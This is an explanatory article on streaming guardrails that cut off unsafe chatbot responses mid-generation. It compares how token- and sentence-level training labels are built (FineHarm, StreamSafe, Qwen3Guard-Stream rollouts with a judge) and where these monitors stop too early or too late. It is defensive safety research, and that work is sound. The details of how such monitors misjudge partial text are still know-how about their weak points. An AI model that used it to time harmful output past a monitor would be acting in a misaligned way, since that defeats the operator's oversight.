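# Finding the point where a streamed AI response becomes unsafe: how the training labels are made, what they cost and how early to stop

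## Checking a response while it is being written

A streaming guardrail checks a chatbot's answer while the chatbot is still writing it, and cuts the answer off if it turns harmful. Chatbots run on large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services send the tokens to the user as they appear. Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models, for example, can receive an answer as a series of small events: one opens the message, others carry the text piece by piece, and a last one closes it. Because users can start reading almost at once, the company that runs the service (the operator) has little time to keep harmful text away from them.

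A guardrail, or guard model, is a classifier that checks a model's input or output against a safety policy. Checking only the input avoids time pressure, because the prompt is complete before the model starts writing, but it is a crude filter. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 6,000 prompts on seven open-weight models. About half of the prompts were labelled malicious in their source datasets, yet only 509 of the 6,000 (8.5%) drew a harmful response from any model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. Part of the gap arises because many of the malicious labels mark prompt injections, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions, rather than requests for harmful content. Still, an operator who refuses every suspicious prompt, instead of checking what the model writes, turns away many people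 whom the model would have answered safely.

### Holding text back or showing it unchecked

Most guardrails that check responses classify the whole response once, after the last token. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this full detection. The operator can hold the response back until the result arrives, which leaves the user waiting with an empty screen. Or the operator can show the text as it is generated and withdraw it if the classifier flags it, but by then the user may have read it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the time between display and result an exposure window.

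Amazon offers its customers a milder version of the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for guardrails on Bedrock, its model service. The default mode buffers one or more chunks of the response and scans them before sending them, which delays each chunk. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so the user may see inappropriate content before the scan finishes, and the guardrail can block only the chunks that come after.

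Both modes already differ from full detection, because the scan starts before the response is complete. Streaming detection, which Li and colleagues call partial detection, means judging a response repeatedly while the model is writing it. Each time, the guardrail judges a prefix, the part of the response from its first token to the current one. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible designs by their schedule of checks. For a response of *n* tokens, a token-level guardrail runs at positions 1, 2, …, *n*, and full detection is the limiting case of a single check at position *n*. The paper's own system runs at the end of each sentence. A response of 500 tokens in 25 sentences would need 500 checks with a token-level guardrail, one with full detection and 25 with SentGuard.

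Checking sentence by sentence also allows a compromise between delaying the response and exposing the user to unsafe text. SentGuard holds each new sentence in a buffer until it passes the check, while the model writes the next one. The user reads about one sentence behind the model and should notice little delay after waiting for the first sentence. If a sentence fails the check, the user never sees it.

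Applications now routinely have to handle responses that are stopped midway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers can end a streamed response on Claude 4 and later models, and the application then receives the text so far with the stop reason "refusal". Under Anthropic's earlier instructions for Claude 4, developers had to write a message for the user and remove or change the refused turn before the conversation could continue.

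### Why fragments mislead a classifier trained on finished text

The easiest way to build a streaming guardrail is to run a classifier trained on finished responses at intervals while the response is being written. Li and colleagues cite products from ProtectAI and GuardrailsAI that work this way. The classifier treats each fragment as a complete answer, although it was never trained on fragments, a mismatch Li and colleagues call a training-inference gap. Each check also reprocesses the text from the start, which wastes computation.

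A classifier trained on complete texts makes errors in both directions when it reads a partial response. Each unsafe example in its training contained all the evidence for its label. Forty tokens into a response, most of that evidence is missing, so the score stays low and the alarm comes late. But a fragment can also look worse than the finished text would. A sentence that has just named a crime may go on to explain how victims can protect themselves, but the classifier judges the fragment as if it were complete. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes the blocking of sensitive but harmless content to this lack of future tokens, and Yu and colleagues say that verdicts are unstable from one token to the next because fragments carry little meaning. The project page for *From Judgment to Interference* reports a clear drop in performance when full-response classifiers read partial text.

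Mishra and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained five guardrails on full responses only and then tested them on the first 30% of each response. The guardrails kept about 85–95% of their full-response score on a measure of how well they rank harmful responses above harmless ones. So a classifier can find much of the information it needs early in a response, even without training on partial responses. A stopping rule also needs a threshold that works at every length. With the threshold chosen for full responses, Mishra and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama Guard flagged almost everything when it was given only the prompt. They did not run any of the guardrails as a live monitor, so they did not measure how often one would wrongly stop an answer.

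According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at Ant Group, most unsafe responses in existing safety datasets become harmful close to the start. A classifier can therefore do well on these datasets by reacting to the prompt or the opening words, which would not help it catch a response that starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later.

### The boundary

To stop a response at the right place, a guardrail needs some notion of where the right place is. Let *x* be the prompt and *p*ₜ the prefix made of the first *t* tokens of the response. Let *J* be a judge, human or machine, that applies the safety policy to a prompt and a prefix and returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The boundary, or unsafe onset, is then

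*b* = min { *t* : *J*(*x*, *p*ₜ) = 1 },

the smallest *t* for which the judge finds the prompt and the first *t* tokens unsafe. If no prefix is unsafe, the response has no boundary. A boundary label marks every prefix with *t* < *b* as safe and every prefix with *t* ≥ *b* as unsafe.

The judge rates the whole prefix rather than its latest token because harm usually lies in a combination of words. The token at position *b* may be an innocent word that completes a harmful instruction. The Ant Group team found that it could not give isolated tokens a stable label for this reason, so it labeled prefixes that grew one sentence at a time.

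The boundary also depends on the policy behind *J*. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. An operator can treat this content as safe or unsafe. Treating it as unsafe adds to the set of unsafe prefixes, so the boundary can move earlier but never later. Two operators can therefore correctly place the boundary of the same response at different tokens.

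Boundary labels also assume that once a response has become unsafe, it stays unsafe. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *Kelp*, proposing that later tokens should not turn an unsafe verdict back to safe "for the purposes of triggering", that is, for deciding whether to stop. This is sensible as a rule for what the guardrail should do. If the system halts at the first harmful passage, no later passage will exist to change the verdict, and later text cannot change the fact that a user has already read harmful instructions. *Kelp* also warns that safe closing remarks can mislead a classifier that reads only the end of a response. For example, a polite reminder to obey the law could lead it to label a response safe despite the harmful instructions above.

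The assumption is weaker as a claim about meaning. An answer about wartime propaganda may open with a line from a leaflet and explain where it comes from and what is wrong with it only in the next sentence. A story may include a threatening speech by a villain. A warning may have to describe a dangerous act before telling the reader not to do it. In each case, a judge could find an early prefix unsafe and the finished text safe, and a guardrail that stops at that prefix cuts off the text that would have made the response safe.

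The Qwen team's procedure avoids the contradiction for responses that are safe as a whole, because it looks for a boundary only in responses already labelled unsafe or controversial. An answer that quotes the leaflet and then condemns it counts as safe at every token, provided the whole answer is labelled correctly. The problem remains when a response quotes something ugly for a good reason and later turns harmful for a different reason. The judge may then put the boundary too early, at the quotation.

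### Three labels for the same prefix

The project page for *From Judgment to Interference* gives an example of a response that becomes unsafe partway through. It begins by stating that poaching is illegal and damages local communities. After the word "However", it addresses readers who have decided to poach anyway and offers them a step-by-step guide. The example contains a placeholder instead of the actual guide.

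A training label for one of the prefixes can record three different things:

- whether the text so far is already unsafe (the boundary label);
- whether this particular response ends up unsafe (the whole-response label, copied back to every prefix);
- how harmful the likely continuations are (the future-risk target, a number between 0 and 1).

| Response so far | Boundary label | Whole-response label, copied back | Future-risk target |
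|---|---|---|---|
| "Poaching is illegal" | safe | unsafe | low |
| … and damaging to local communities. | safe | unsafe | low |
| … However, | safe | unsafe | uncertain, probably higher |
| … here is a step-by-step guide | safe, or unsafe to a strict judge | unsafe | high |
| … [first harmful instruction] | unsafe | unsafe | close to 1 |

The row with the offer of a guide is the awkward case for boundary labels because the response offers harmful content but doesn't yet contain any. Kavumba and colleagues discuss a similar opening, which promises instructions for a weapon and breaks off before the first step. They note that a boundary detector may still classify it as safe because no explicit violation has appeared. A guardrail that follows such labels perfectly will let the offer through and flag the first instruction. The user will see that instruction unless the operator holds text in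 a buffer before displaying it.

Copying the whole-response label back to each prefix has the opposite fault. It marks the statement that poaching is illegal as unsafe because of what the model wrote afterward. Kavumba and colleagues object that ordinary openings such as "I", "The" and "This" are labeled unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe response. They say that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a guardrail system from 2025, trains on prefixes labeled this way. For its test set, the Ant Group team took safe prefixes and had a model continue them safely. If the original response turned harmful, the same prefix now has two opposite copied labels, while its boundary label is safe in both cases.

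For the future-risk target, Kavumba and colleagues define the value of a prefix as

*V*(*x*, *p*ₜ) = E[ *O*(*x*, *p*ₜ followed by a continuation) ],

where *O* is a judge that scores completed responses from 0 to 1 and E is the average over the continuations that a chosen model, or mixture of models, would plausibly write. Suppose the model wrote eight continuations after "However," and five of them contained a guide that the judge scored 1, while the other three turned to licensed hunting and scored 0. The target would be 5/8. A more cautious model might produce no guides at all, and the same words would then get a target of 0. The number describes the prefix together with the models that continue it.

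Copied labels and future-risk targets are more closely related than the table suggests. If the response came from the same model that writes the continuations, its whole-response label is the outcome of one continuation, and the future-risk target is the average outcome of many. A guardrail trained on a large dataset with copied labels will also tend toward an average, since both safe and unsafe responses can begin with "I". That average depends on how many of the dataset's responses are harmful. The share is about 44% in FineHarm, the training dataset that Li, Sheng and colleagues built, but 3.7% in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, where seven models answered the prompts. A guardrail trained on a dataset like FineHarm will therefore assign far too high a risk to an opening like "I" in ordinary use.

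In April 2026 Kavumba and colleagues introduced StreamGuard, a guardrail trained to predict future risk. They say existing text-based streaming guardrails commonly treat the task as boundary detection, which means finding the earliest prefix at which a response has already become unsafe. They count guardrails that read the writing model's internal activations as a separate line of work. Their main example of boundary detection is Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the Qwen team described in an October 2025 technical report and which rates the response as safe, controversial or unsafe at every token. Its labeling method fits that description, because a token becomes the "boundary token" only if a judge model finds the prefix unsafe. The Qwen team also samples continuations as part of the labeling, but the judge rates the text in its current state without predicting what follows. The boundary token and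 all later ones take the label of the whole response, and the earlier ones count as safe. The team therefore had to locate the boundary in each unsafe response, starting from data with a single label per response.

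## Labelling by hand, by sentence and by word

The most direct way to find where a response becomes unsafe is to have people read it and mark the point. This works only if different people mark roughly the same point. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from studies of abusive comments, in which annotators highlighted the words that made a comment offensive. Researchers call these words toxic spans.

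### How often annotators agree

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find toxic spans in text. To create the data, crowd workers highlighted the words that made a comment toxic in about 10,600 online comments that earlier raters had judged toxic. Two to seven workers labelled each comment, and a character counted as toxic if most of them had highlighted it. The organisers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa averaged 0.61 on a first set of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on larger samples of up to 1,000.

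Much of the task was spotting insults. Most spans in the training data were single words, with "stupid" and "idiot" among the most common. The competition scored systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged text that is toxic) with recall (the share of toxic text that is flagged). A program that looked words up in a list scored 65.0, against 70.8 for the winner, but a guide to committing a crime may contain no words that identify it as harmful. The span labels also missed some insults, such as a comment calling somebody a despicable piece of trash. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) found that about 20% of the competition's test comments have no toxic span, although raters had judged every one of those comments toxic.

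Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had three crowd workers classify each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. For the hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers then highlighted the words that justified the label. The paper reports a single agreement figure of 0.46, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, give separate agreement figures for the labels and the highlighted words, both for HateXplain and for HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), the annotators were students whom the researchers trained in three rounds, and they tended to highlight either individual words or the entire sentence.

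| Dataset | Who highlighted the words | Agreement on the label | Agreement on the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2021 Task 5 | crowd workers | – | 0.61 on 35 comments, above 0.55 on larger samples |
| HateXplain | crowd workers | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | two experts | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| TRuST | three students | 0.56 | 0.55 |

(The SemEval figures are kappa, the others alpha.)

In HateXplain and TRuST, annotators agreed about as well on which words to mark as on the label. Deciding what counts as offensive may therefore be as hard as locating it in the text. The comparison is rough because HateXplain's workers highlighted words only in posts that a majority had already called hateful or offensive.

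None of these figures measures agreement on where a response becomes harmful. Suppose two annotators label a 300-token response, and one marks everything from token 101 onward as harmful while the other starts at token 131. They agree on 270 of the 300 tokens, and kappa is 0.79, higher than any value in the table. But their boundaries are 30 tokens apart, enough for a user to read a sentence or two of harmful text.

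### Leaving out the disputed cases

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* cites low agreement between annotators as a reason not to label individual tokens by hand. To test how quickly Qwen3Guard-Stream reacts, the Qwen team instead split each response into sentences and asked annotators for the earliest one in which the content becomes unsafe or controversial. Sentences are easier to agree on, since two people who differ by a few words will usually still pick the same one. The team then dropped every sample with inconsistent annotations, which left 813 final responses and 569 samples in which the model's reasoning text comes before the response.

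Dropping disputed cases makes a test set cleaner, but it also raises the scores measured on it. Suppose two annotators pick the same sentence in 800 of 1,000 responses, and a guardrail stops in that sentence 90% of the time. In the other 200 responses, the guardrail can match at most one of the two annotators, so its average agreement with an annotator is at most 50%. Over all 1,000 responses, it would agree with a randomly chosen annotator at most 82% of the time, but its score on the 800 undisputed responses would be 90%. The Qwen team's description of its test set gives neither the agreement rate nor the number of samples dropped, so nobody can make this correction for the real data.

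The dropped responses are also unlikely to be random. People disagree most where the onset is gradual, or where a response offers something harmful before providing it, as in the poaching example. A test set without such cases gives little evidence of how a guardrail handles them. The 300 responses with human-marked tokens in *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on a streaming guardrail that needs no token labels, have the same limitation, because the researchers picked responses "where unsafe spans are easy to localize". Mathew and colleagues likewise set aside 919 posts on which each of the three annotators had chosen a different class.

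Muscato and colleagues argue that a majority vote erases disagreement that may be reasonable, so they train hate-speech classifiers on the spread of annotators' answers instead. On HateXplain, training this way brought one of their methods closer to the annotators' spread of labels, and its accuracy on majority labels fell by only about one point. Boundaries could be labelled the same way, with each prefix scored by the share of annotators whose chosen sentence it includes. If three annotators choose sentences 4, 4 and 6, the prefix ending at sentence 3 would get a score of 0, those ending at sentences 4 and 5 would get 2/3, and every later one would get 1.

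### FineHarm: labels for individual words

Hand-labelling a few hundred responses for a test is feasible, but training a guardrail takes tens of thousands. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, without human annotators for the fine-grained labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect responses with a single label each. Most come from WildGuard, a public safety dataset. For more harmful examples, the team had an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 answer further prompts and let three existing moderation tools vote on the results.
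2. Have an LLM split each response into sentences and label each sentence as harmful or harmless.
3. Keep only the responses whose labels are consistent. A harmful response must contain at least one harmful sentence, and a benign response must contain none.
4. In each harmful sentence, run a part-of-speech tagger, mark the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and leave function words such as "for" and "this" as benign. In harmless sentences, every word is benign.

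The LLM in step 2 sees the whole response at once, so it can judge an early sentence by what follows. Its instructions are broad, telling it to mark sentences that are "harmful or sensitive". One example in the prompt shows that even an offer of harmful content counts. A sentence that announces detailed steps for hurting a public figure is labelled harmful, although it contains none of the steps.

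Step 3 appears to have removed many of the benign responses. Li and colleagues started with 14,064 harmful and 29,564 benign responses, and FineHarm contains 12,837 harmful and 16,245 benign ones. If the consistency rule accounts for the whole difference, it removed 9% of the harmful responses and 45% of the benign ones. The LLM must then have marked at least one sentence as harmful or sensitive in nearly half of the responses labelled benign. Some of these were probably mislabelled, but many would be harmless text on a sensitive subject. That kind of text sets off false alarms, and FineHarm has none of it left for training or testing.

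The poaching example shows why the word labels give no single boundary. The opening statement that poaching is illegal is harmless, so all its words are labelled benign, including "poaching". The next sentence offers a guide to readers "who are determined to pursue this criminal activity". The LLM would probably label it harmful, as it does the similar sentence in its prompt. In the quoted phrase, the rule would then mark "determined", "pursue", "criminal" and "activity" as harmful and the other words as benign (if the tagger treats "are" as a function word). The label would switch between benign and harmful five times in these eight words.

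Taking the first harmful word as the boundary doesn't help much. That word is "determined", and at that point the response has neither given nor offered any instructions. Boundary labels also mark every token after the onset as unsafe, even when the later text is harmless. In one FineHarm example, a user asks for sorted numbers, a poem about the ocean, a way into someone's private email and a breakfast recipe, and the model supplies all four. The recipe would be unsafe under boundary labels, but it stays benign under FineHarm's rule, which marks words only in the harmful sentences.

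Li and colleagues point out that harmful words are spread roughly evenly over the responses, and infer that a model is unlikely to learn a shortcut based on position. But an even spread is weak evidence about where the boundaries fall, because a response that is harmful throughout also has evenly spread harmful words, and its boundary is at the start. The Ant Group team, which built its own benchmark partly for this reason, inspected the word labels and found substantial noise.

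### The methods that FineHarm's makers rejected

Before settling on parts of speech, Li and colleagues tried two other ways to find harmful words:

- **Likelihood gaps.** They fed each harmful response to two versions of the same model, one with safety training and one without, and compared the probability that each version gave to every token. A token counted as harmful if the probabilities differed by about 0.5 or more.
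- **Deletion.** They asked GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and counted the deleted words as harmful.

The team checked samples by hand and found neither method reliable. Some of the deletion method's errors may have come from its prompt. One example in the prompt sensibly deletes "fraud" and "theft" from a sentence about financial crime, but another deletes "regardless of" from a sentence about treating people kindly whatever their beliefs.

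The team then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter guardrail on each kind of label and measured its macro F1, the average of the F1 for benign responses and the F1 for harmful ones. It was 89.9 with the likelihood labels, 92.8 with the deletion labels and 97.9 with the part-of-speech labels. These scores don't prove that the part-of-speech labels are the most accurate, because Li and colleagues calculated all their metrics at the response level. A harmful response counts as correct if the guardrail flags it, no matter which words triggered the flag.

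Word labels can do well on such a test even if they mark the wrong words. FineHarm's harmful responses to harmful prompts average about 416 words, with 33% of them labelled harmful, so a typical one has well over a hundred marked words. A benign response has none. The word labels therefore repeat the whole-response label many times, and a rule that marked the wrong third of the words might also score highly. The comparison shows which labels make the best response classifier, but the only evidence that the word labels mark the right words is the team's own reading of examples.

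### What training on FineHarm gained

The guardrail that Li and colleagues trained on these labels is the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). It consists of a Qwen2.5 language model with two small classifiers on top: a token scorer, which rates every token as it arrives, and a holistic scorer, which rates the whole response from its last token. Training minimises

*L* = *α* · *L*_tok + (1 − *α*) · *L*_hol + *β* · *L*_logic.

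*L*_tok measures the token scorer's errors against the word labels, and *L*_hol the holistic scorer's errors against the whole-response label. The third part ties the scorers together. If *h* is the holistic score and *q* the highest score of any token, then

*L*_logic = −log(1 − *h* + *h* · *q*).

If the holistic scorer gives a response 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. The penalty trains the model to treat every harmful response as containing at least one harmful token. Removing it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter version's macro F1 from 97.9 to 92.5.

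The penalty always falls as *q* rises, so it can push token scores up but never down. Only the word labels train the token scorer to give harmless text low scores. This would explain the frequent false alarms the team saw when it set *α* to 0, which removes the word labels from training. After training, SCM no longer needs the holistic scorer, and it stops a response once a set number of tokens have scored as harmful.

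For comparison, the team trained ordinary classifiers on FineHarm's complete responses and then ran them on growing fragments. The 7-billion-parameter version did badly:

| Method | Benign responses passed | Harmful responses caught | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B classifier on full responses | 93.3% | 92.3% | 92.8 |
| The same classifier on fragments | 63.2% | 98.4% | 78.6 |
| SCM-7B, token by token | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.5 |
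| Flagging every response to a harmful prompt | 62.5% | 98.8% | 78.3 |

On fragments, the classifier caught more of the harmful responses than before, but it also stopped 37% of the benign ones, and these false alarms caused nearly all of the drop in its performance.

The last row is calculated from FineHarm's composition rather than measured in an experiment, and shows how a rule that looks only at the prompt would do. Almost all of the harmful responses (12,677 of 12,837) answer harmful prompts, and so do 6,091 of the 16,245 benign ones. The classifier's results on fragments are within a percentage point of this rule's on every measure. This is what one would expect from a classifier that has to judge a response after a few words, though it doesn't prove that the classifier was reacting to the prompt. SCM passes far more benign responses than the rule does, so it must have learned to use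 the response itself.

Of the four classifiers the team tested, the 7B one lost the most points on fragments. The others lost between 3 and 10. The 1.5-billion-parameter classifier scored 98.2 on full responses, slightly better than SCM-7B. SCM's achievement is to score nearly as well as a good full-response classifier without waiting for the response to end.

The same pipeline produced the training and test labels, so it's uncertain how far these scores carry over to other data. Li and colleagues split FineHarm 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets after the LLM had labelled the sentences and the filter had removed the inconsistent responses. If the LLM tends to label some harmless subject as harmful, SCM can learn the same error, and the test set won't contain the responses that would expose it.

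On the 300 easy responses in *NExT-Guard*, both SCM-7B and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop before the first token that annotators had marked as unsafe. *NExT-Guard* suggests that both models may be reacting to keywords. FineHarm's rule could encourage this, because it labels every noun in a harmful sentence as harmful, whatever the noun means.

### Judging growing prefixes

A judge can also find the boundary directly by reading the response in stages. It judges the prompt with the first sentence of the response, then with the first two sentences, then the first three, and stops at the first prefix it finds unsafe. The last sentence added is the onset sentence, which determines the boundary labels.

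The Ant Group team labelled its benchmark this way, with the language model Kimi-K2.6 as the judge, and verified 210 of the samples by hand. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the team recorded where the onset sentence starts. A response counts as safe only if the judge finds every prefix safe.

In the poaching example, the judge would stop at the offer of a guide or, if it is lenient, at the first harmful instruction. Either way it marks one position, and unlike FineHarm's LLM, it cannot see the text that follows.

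This method locates the onset only to within a sentence. If the onset sentence runs from token *s* + 1 to token *e*, and the judge would find every prefix shorter than *b* tokens safe and every prefix of *b* or more tokens unsafe, then *s* < *b* ≤ *e*. Marking the start of the sentence can therefore put the onset a few words too early. But the judge never has to rate half a sentence, so it can take account of a warning at the end of the sentence.

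Stopping at the first unsafe verdict makes the method sensitive to false alarms by the judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of safe prefixes, its errors are independent, and ten safe sentences come before the real onset, the chance of stopping too early is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The real figure may be lower, because each prefix contains the one before it and the errors are probably not independent. Missing the onset is less serious, because the judge checks again one sentence later. The labels will therefore tend to be too early, especially in responses with a long harmless opening, which are the most important ones for training a streaming guardrail.

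### StreamSafe

StreamSafe, which Yu and colleagues built to train SentGuard, is the largest dataset of sentence-level prefixes described here. It has about 62,000 examples, of which 8,900 are full conversations and the rest are conversations cut off partway through the response. Some of the full conversations come from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. For the others, the team generated potentially harmful questions and had language models write both safe and unsafe answers, so that a guardrail cannot predict the label from the question alone.

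In StreamSafe, Yu and colleagues use a single annotation per unsafe response, the earliest sentence with unsafe evidence, to label all its prefixes, instead of having a judge rate each one. Prefixes that end before this sentence are labelled safe, and those that go further are labelled unsafe.

The team trains on a selection of prefixes, sampled more densely near the onset. For an unsafe response of 20 pieces with the onset in piece 9, the rule produces two safe examples, one ending after piece 8 and one ending at a random earlier piece, and four unsafe examples, ending after pieces 9, 10, 11 and 20. Most of these examples end close to the change from safe to unsafe. A safe response yields only two examples, one cut off early and one complete. The published totals don't quite fit a maximum of six examples per response, since the training set has 49,000 partial conversations for 7,000 full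 ones. Yu and colleagues must have run the rule more than once or added prefixes in some other way.

The pieces are often shorter than sentences because the program that splits the text also cuts at commas. This can produce wrong labels if the annotator marks a whole sentence. Suppose the annotator picks the sentence that offers the poaching guide, which starts with "However,". The comma ends the first piece, so the rule would label the response unsafe at "However,", when it has only said that poaching is illegal and damages local communities. Yu and colleagues don't discuss this case.

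StreamSafe also has an "uncertain" class for prefixes that show signs of risk but not enough evidence for a confident verdict. The offer of a guide would fit this class, and an operator could then watch the response more closely instead of stopping it. But the rule for deriving prefix labels assigns only "safe" and "unsafe", and the published statistics count uncertain and unsafe examples together. This makes it unclear how many prefixes near the onset are labelled uncertain, or how they got that label.

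Yu and colleagues also don't name the annotator. They recruited no crowd workers or other outside annotators. They refer to an "annotation pipeline", and they inspected a subset of the examples themselves to check that the onset sentence was plausible. They used commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for some of the generation and evaluation. A language model most likely picked the onset sentences, but they don't confirm this or report how many errors their inspection found. They also looked for labels that change from unsafe back to safe as the prefix grows, and treated such a change as a sign that the earlier label might need correcting. This keeps the labels consistent, but it may also hide cases in which later text does make an earlier passage acceptable.

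The prefix labels change what a guardrail learns. Adding them to training on full conversations raised the share of unsafe responses that SentGuard caught within two of its pieces from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues did not build. They say the gain does not come merely from a lower threshold, because it persists later in the response. The comparison leaves out the false alarm rates for both versions, so it is hard to be sure.

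Sentence-level labels suit SentGuard, which gives one verdict per piece of the response. Qwen3Guard-Stream gives a verdict at every token, so its training labels have to mark where inside the sentence the response becomes unsafe.

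## Labelling each token with sampled continuations and a judge

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two tests, applied to each prefix of a response, that turn one label per response into one per token. In the first, language models continue the prefix several times, and a classifier checks how often the result is harmful. In the second, a judge model decides whether the prefix is already unsafe. The boundary is the first token at which both tests flag the prefix.

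### The procedure

Qwen3Guard comes in two versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete response and writes a verdict, while Qwen3Guard-Stream is the streaming guardrail that needs the token labels. The team takes a response already labelled unsafe or controversial and goes through these steps for each token *t*:

1. Take the prefix *p*ₜ, which ends at token *t*.
2. Have several different language models continue the prefix, which gives *k* rollouts, *r*₁ to *r*ₖ.
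3. Join each rollout to the prefix and have Qwen3Guard-Gen classify the completed text.
4. Flag the prefix if at least 85% of the completed texts are unsafe or controversial.
5. Show each flagged prefix to the judge, a large general-purpose model called Qwen3-235B-A22B, and ask whether the text is unsafe in its current state, without predicting what follows.

Let *G* be 1 if Qwen3Guard-Gen finds a completed text unsafe or controversial and 0 otherwise, and let *J* be 1 if the judge finds a prefix unsafe and 0 otherwise. The share of harmful rollouts is

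*s*(*t*) = (1/*k*) · Σⱼ *G*(*p*ₜ + *r*ⱼ),

and the boundary is

*b* = min { *t* : *s*(*t*) ≥ 0.85 and *J*(*p*ₜ) = 1 }.

Tokens before *b* count as safe. Token *b* and all later ones take the label of the whole response, which is either unsafe or controversial.

The second test is needed because a language model may continue harmless text in a harmful way. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the sampling models have little safety training. Nine out of ten continuations might then be harmful even if the response so far is only the word "The". The high share is due to the request and the models, since the word itself is harmless. The judge assesses only the text so far, so it should find it safe.

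The team settled on 85% after pilot experiments in which this threshold agreed well with human annotations. It doesn't give figures for the agreement.

### Ten rollouts on the poaching example

The poaching response shows how the tests interact. The numbers below are invented and assume ten rollouts per prefix.

| Response so far | Harmful rollouts | Judge | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching is illegal and damaging to local communities. | 2 of 10 | not asked | safe |
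| … However, | 9 of 10 | safe | safe |
| … here is a step-by-step guide | 10 of 10 | safe | safe |
| … [first harmful instruction] | 10 of 10 | unsafe | unsafe |

The boundary falls at the first instruction. Without the judge, it would fall at "However,", and the guardrail would learn to stop a response that so far contains only a condemnation of poaching.

Changing the threshold alone makes no difference here. At 50% or at 95%, the first instruction is still the only prefix in the table that both tests flag. The threshold and the sampling models start to matter when the judge is stricter:

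| Setting | Boundary |
|---|---|
| Original judge, threshold of 50%, 85% or 95% | first instruction |
| Judge that treats an offer as unsafe | offer of a guide |
| Same judge, more cautious sampling models (7 of 10 harmful at the offer) | first instruction |
| Judge that already objects to "However," | "However," |
| Same judge, threshold of 95% | offer of a guide |

Cautious sampling models can push the boundary even later. They might stop after the first instruction and add a refusal. The completed text would still contain the instruction, so Qwen3Guard-Gen should label it unsafe. But if the refusal caused it to label two out of ten completions safe, the unsafe share would be 80% and the boundary would move to a later instruction.

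Some evidence suggests that the choice of sampling model matters. Kavumba and colleagues, who calculate future-risk targets from sampled continuations, trained one version of their guardrail on continuations from Llama 3 8B and another on those from Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama version stopped 93.8% of unsafe test responses in time, and the Qwen version stopped 85.9%. Their targets are calculated without a judge that could correct bias in the continuations, so boundary labels, which do use a judge, may be less sensitive to the sampling model.

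### Where the idea comes from

Labelling by rollout began in mathematics. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, so its training data must show where solutions go wrong. Paying people to mark the steps is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used sampling instead in *Math-Shepherd*. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it eight times and compared the answers with the known correct one. Under their hard rule, a step is good if at least one completion reaches the correct answer; under their soft rule, its score is the share that do.

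In process reward models, the counterpart to the boundary is the first wrong step in a faulty solution. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), earlier research had shown that finding this step is enough.

The Qwen3Guard procedure was "inspired by Zhang et al. (2025)", a paper from the same team at Alibaba titled *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained process reward models on labels from sampling, a judge model and people. They tested whether each model could find the first mistake in a solution, or recognise that there was none. The two middle columns below give results on olympiad problems, and the last column gives the average across four sets of problems.

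| Source of labels | Training samples | First mistakes found | Correct solutions recognised | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 860,000 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |

The model trained on sampling labels marked more than half of the correct olympiad solutions as containing mistakes. This is probably because the completing model often fails at such hard problems even when it starts from a correct step, so that step is labelled wrong because of a later error. The Qwen3Guard team meant its judge to prevent the same kind of mislabelling, where safe text is labelled unsafe because of harmful text that comes later.

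Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that sampling estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer later, whereas a process reward model is supposed to check whether the current step is correct. A future-risk target differs from a boundary label in the same way.

To fix this, they combined the two methods. They kept a solution only if sampling and the judge placed the first mistake at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A model trained on these solutions did much better than one trained on all the sampling labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Adding sampling to the judge therefore reduced the training data needed but did not clearly make the model more accurate.

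A later result is more favourable to combining the two methods. The team's final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on labels that both methods agreed on, scored 73.5 on the same test, while the judge model scored 61.2 when asked to find the mistakes itself. A small model can evidently outperform the judge that helped label its data, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from sampling and how much from training a specialised model on a large dataset.

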